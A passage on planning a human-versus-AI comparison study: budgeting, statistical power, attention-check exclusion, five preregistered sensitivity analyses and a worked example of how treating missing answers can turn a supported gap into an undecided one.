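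Opening questions at fixed times removes the reward for rushing and lets the software save each person's current answer after 5 and 10 minutes without interrupting them. Someone who accidentally misses 9% of easy checks has about a 0.3% chance of being excluded.

Participants would cost $10,000, plus at most $2,000 in bonuses, excluding rooms and staff. With the variances from the invented test and a correlation of 0.5 between human and AI scores, the margin of error on the gap is about ±5 points, and the study could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points. If a gap of 3 points would matter to users of the result, this study is too small. Most of the extra money should then go toward adding questions, because they contribute the largest share of the remaining variance.

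The researchers also fix five sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under other reasonable choices:

1. include everyone who failed the attention checks;
2. count all missing answers as wrong, then all as right;
3. remove the five questions that move the gap furthest in the system's favour;
4. score people on their saved answers at 5 and 10 minutes;
5. leave out blanks, and compare the two sides only on questions that both answered.

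The claim counts as supported only if the interval for the gap stays above zero in the main analysis and in the first two of these. The other three show how much the result depends on a few questions, the time limit and the treatment of blanks.

Suppose the system scores 68% and people score 62%. The gap is +6 points, with an interval from about +1 to +11, so the main analysis supports the claim. But if dropouts left 50 of the 1,000 assigned questions unopened, counting those as right raises the human score to 63.9%. The gap falls to about +4, with an interval from −1 to +9, so the researchers have to report the result as undecided.
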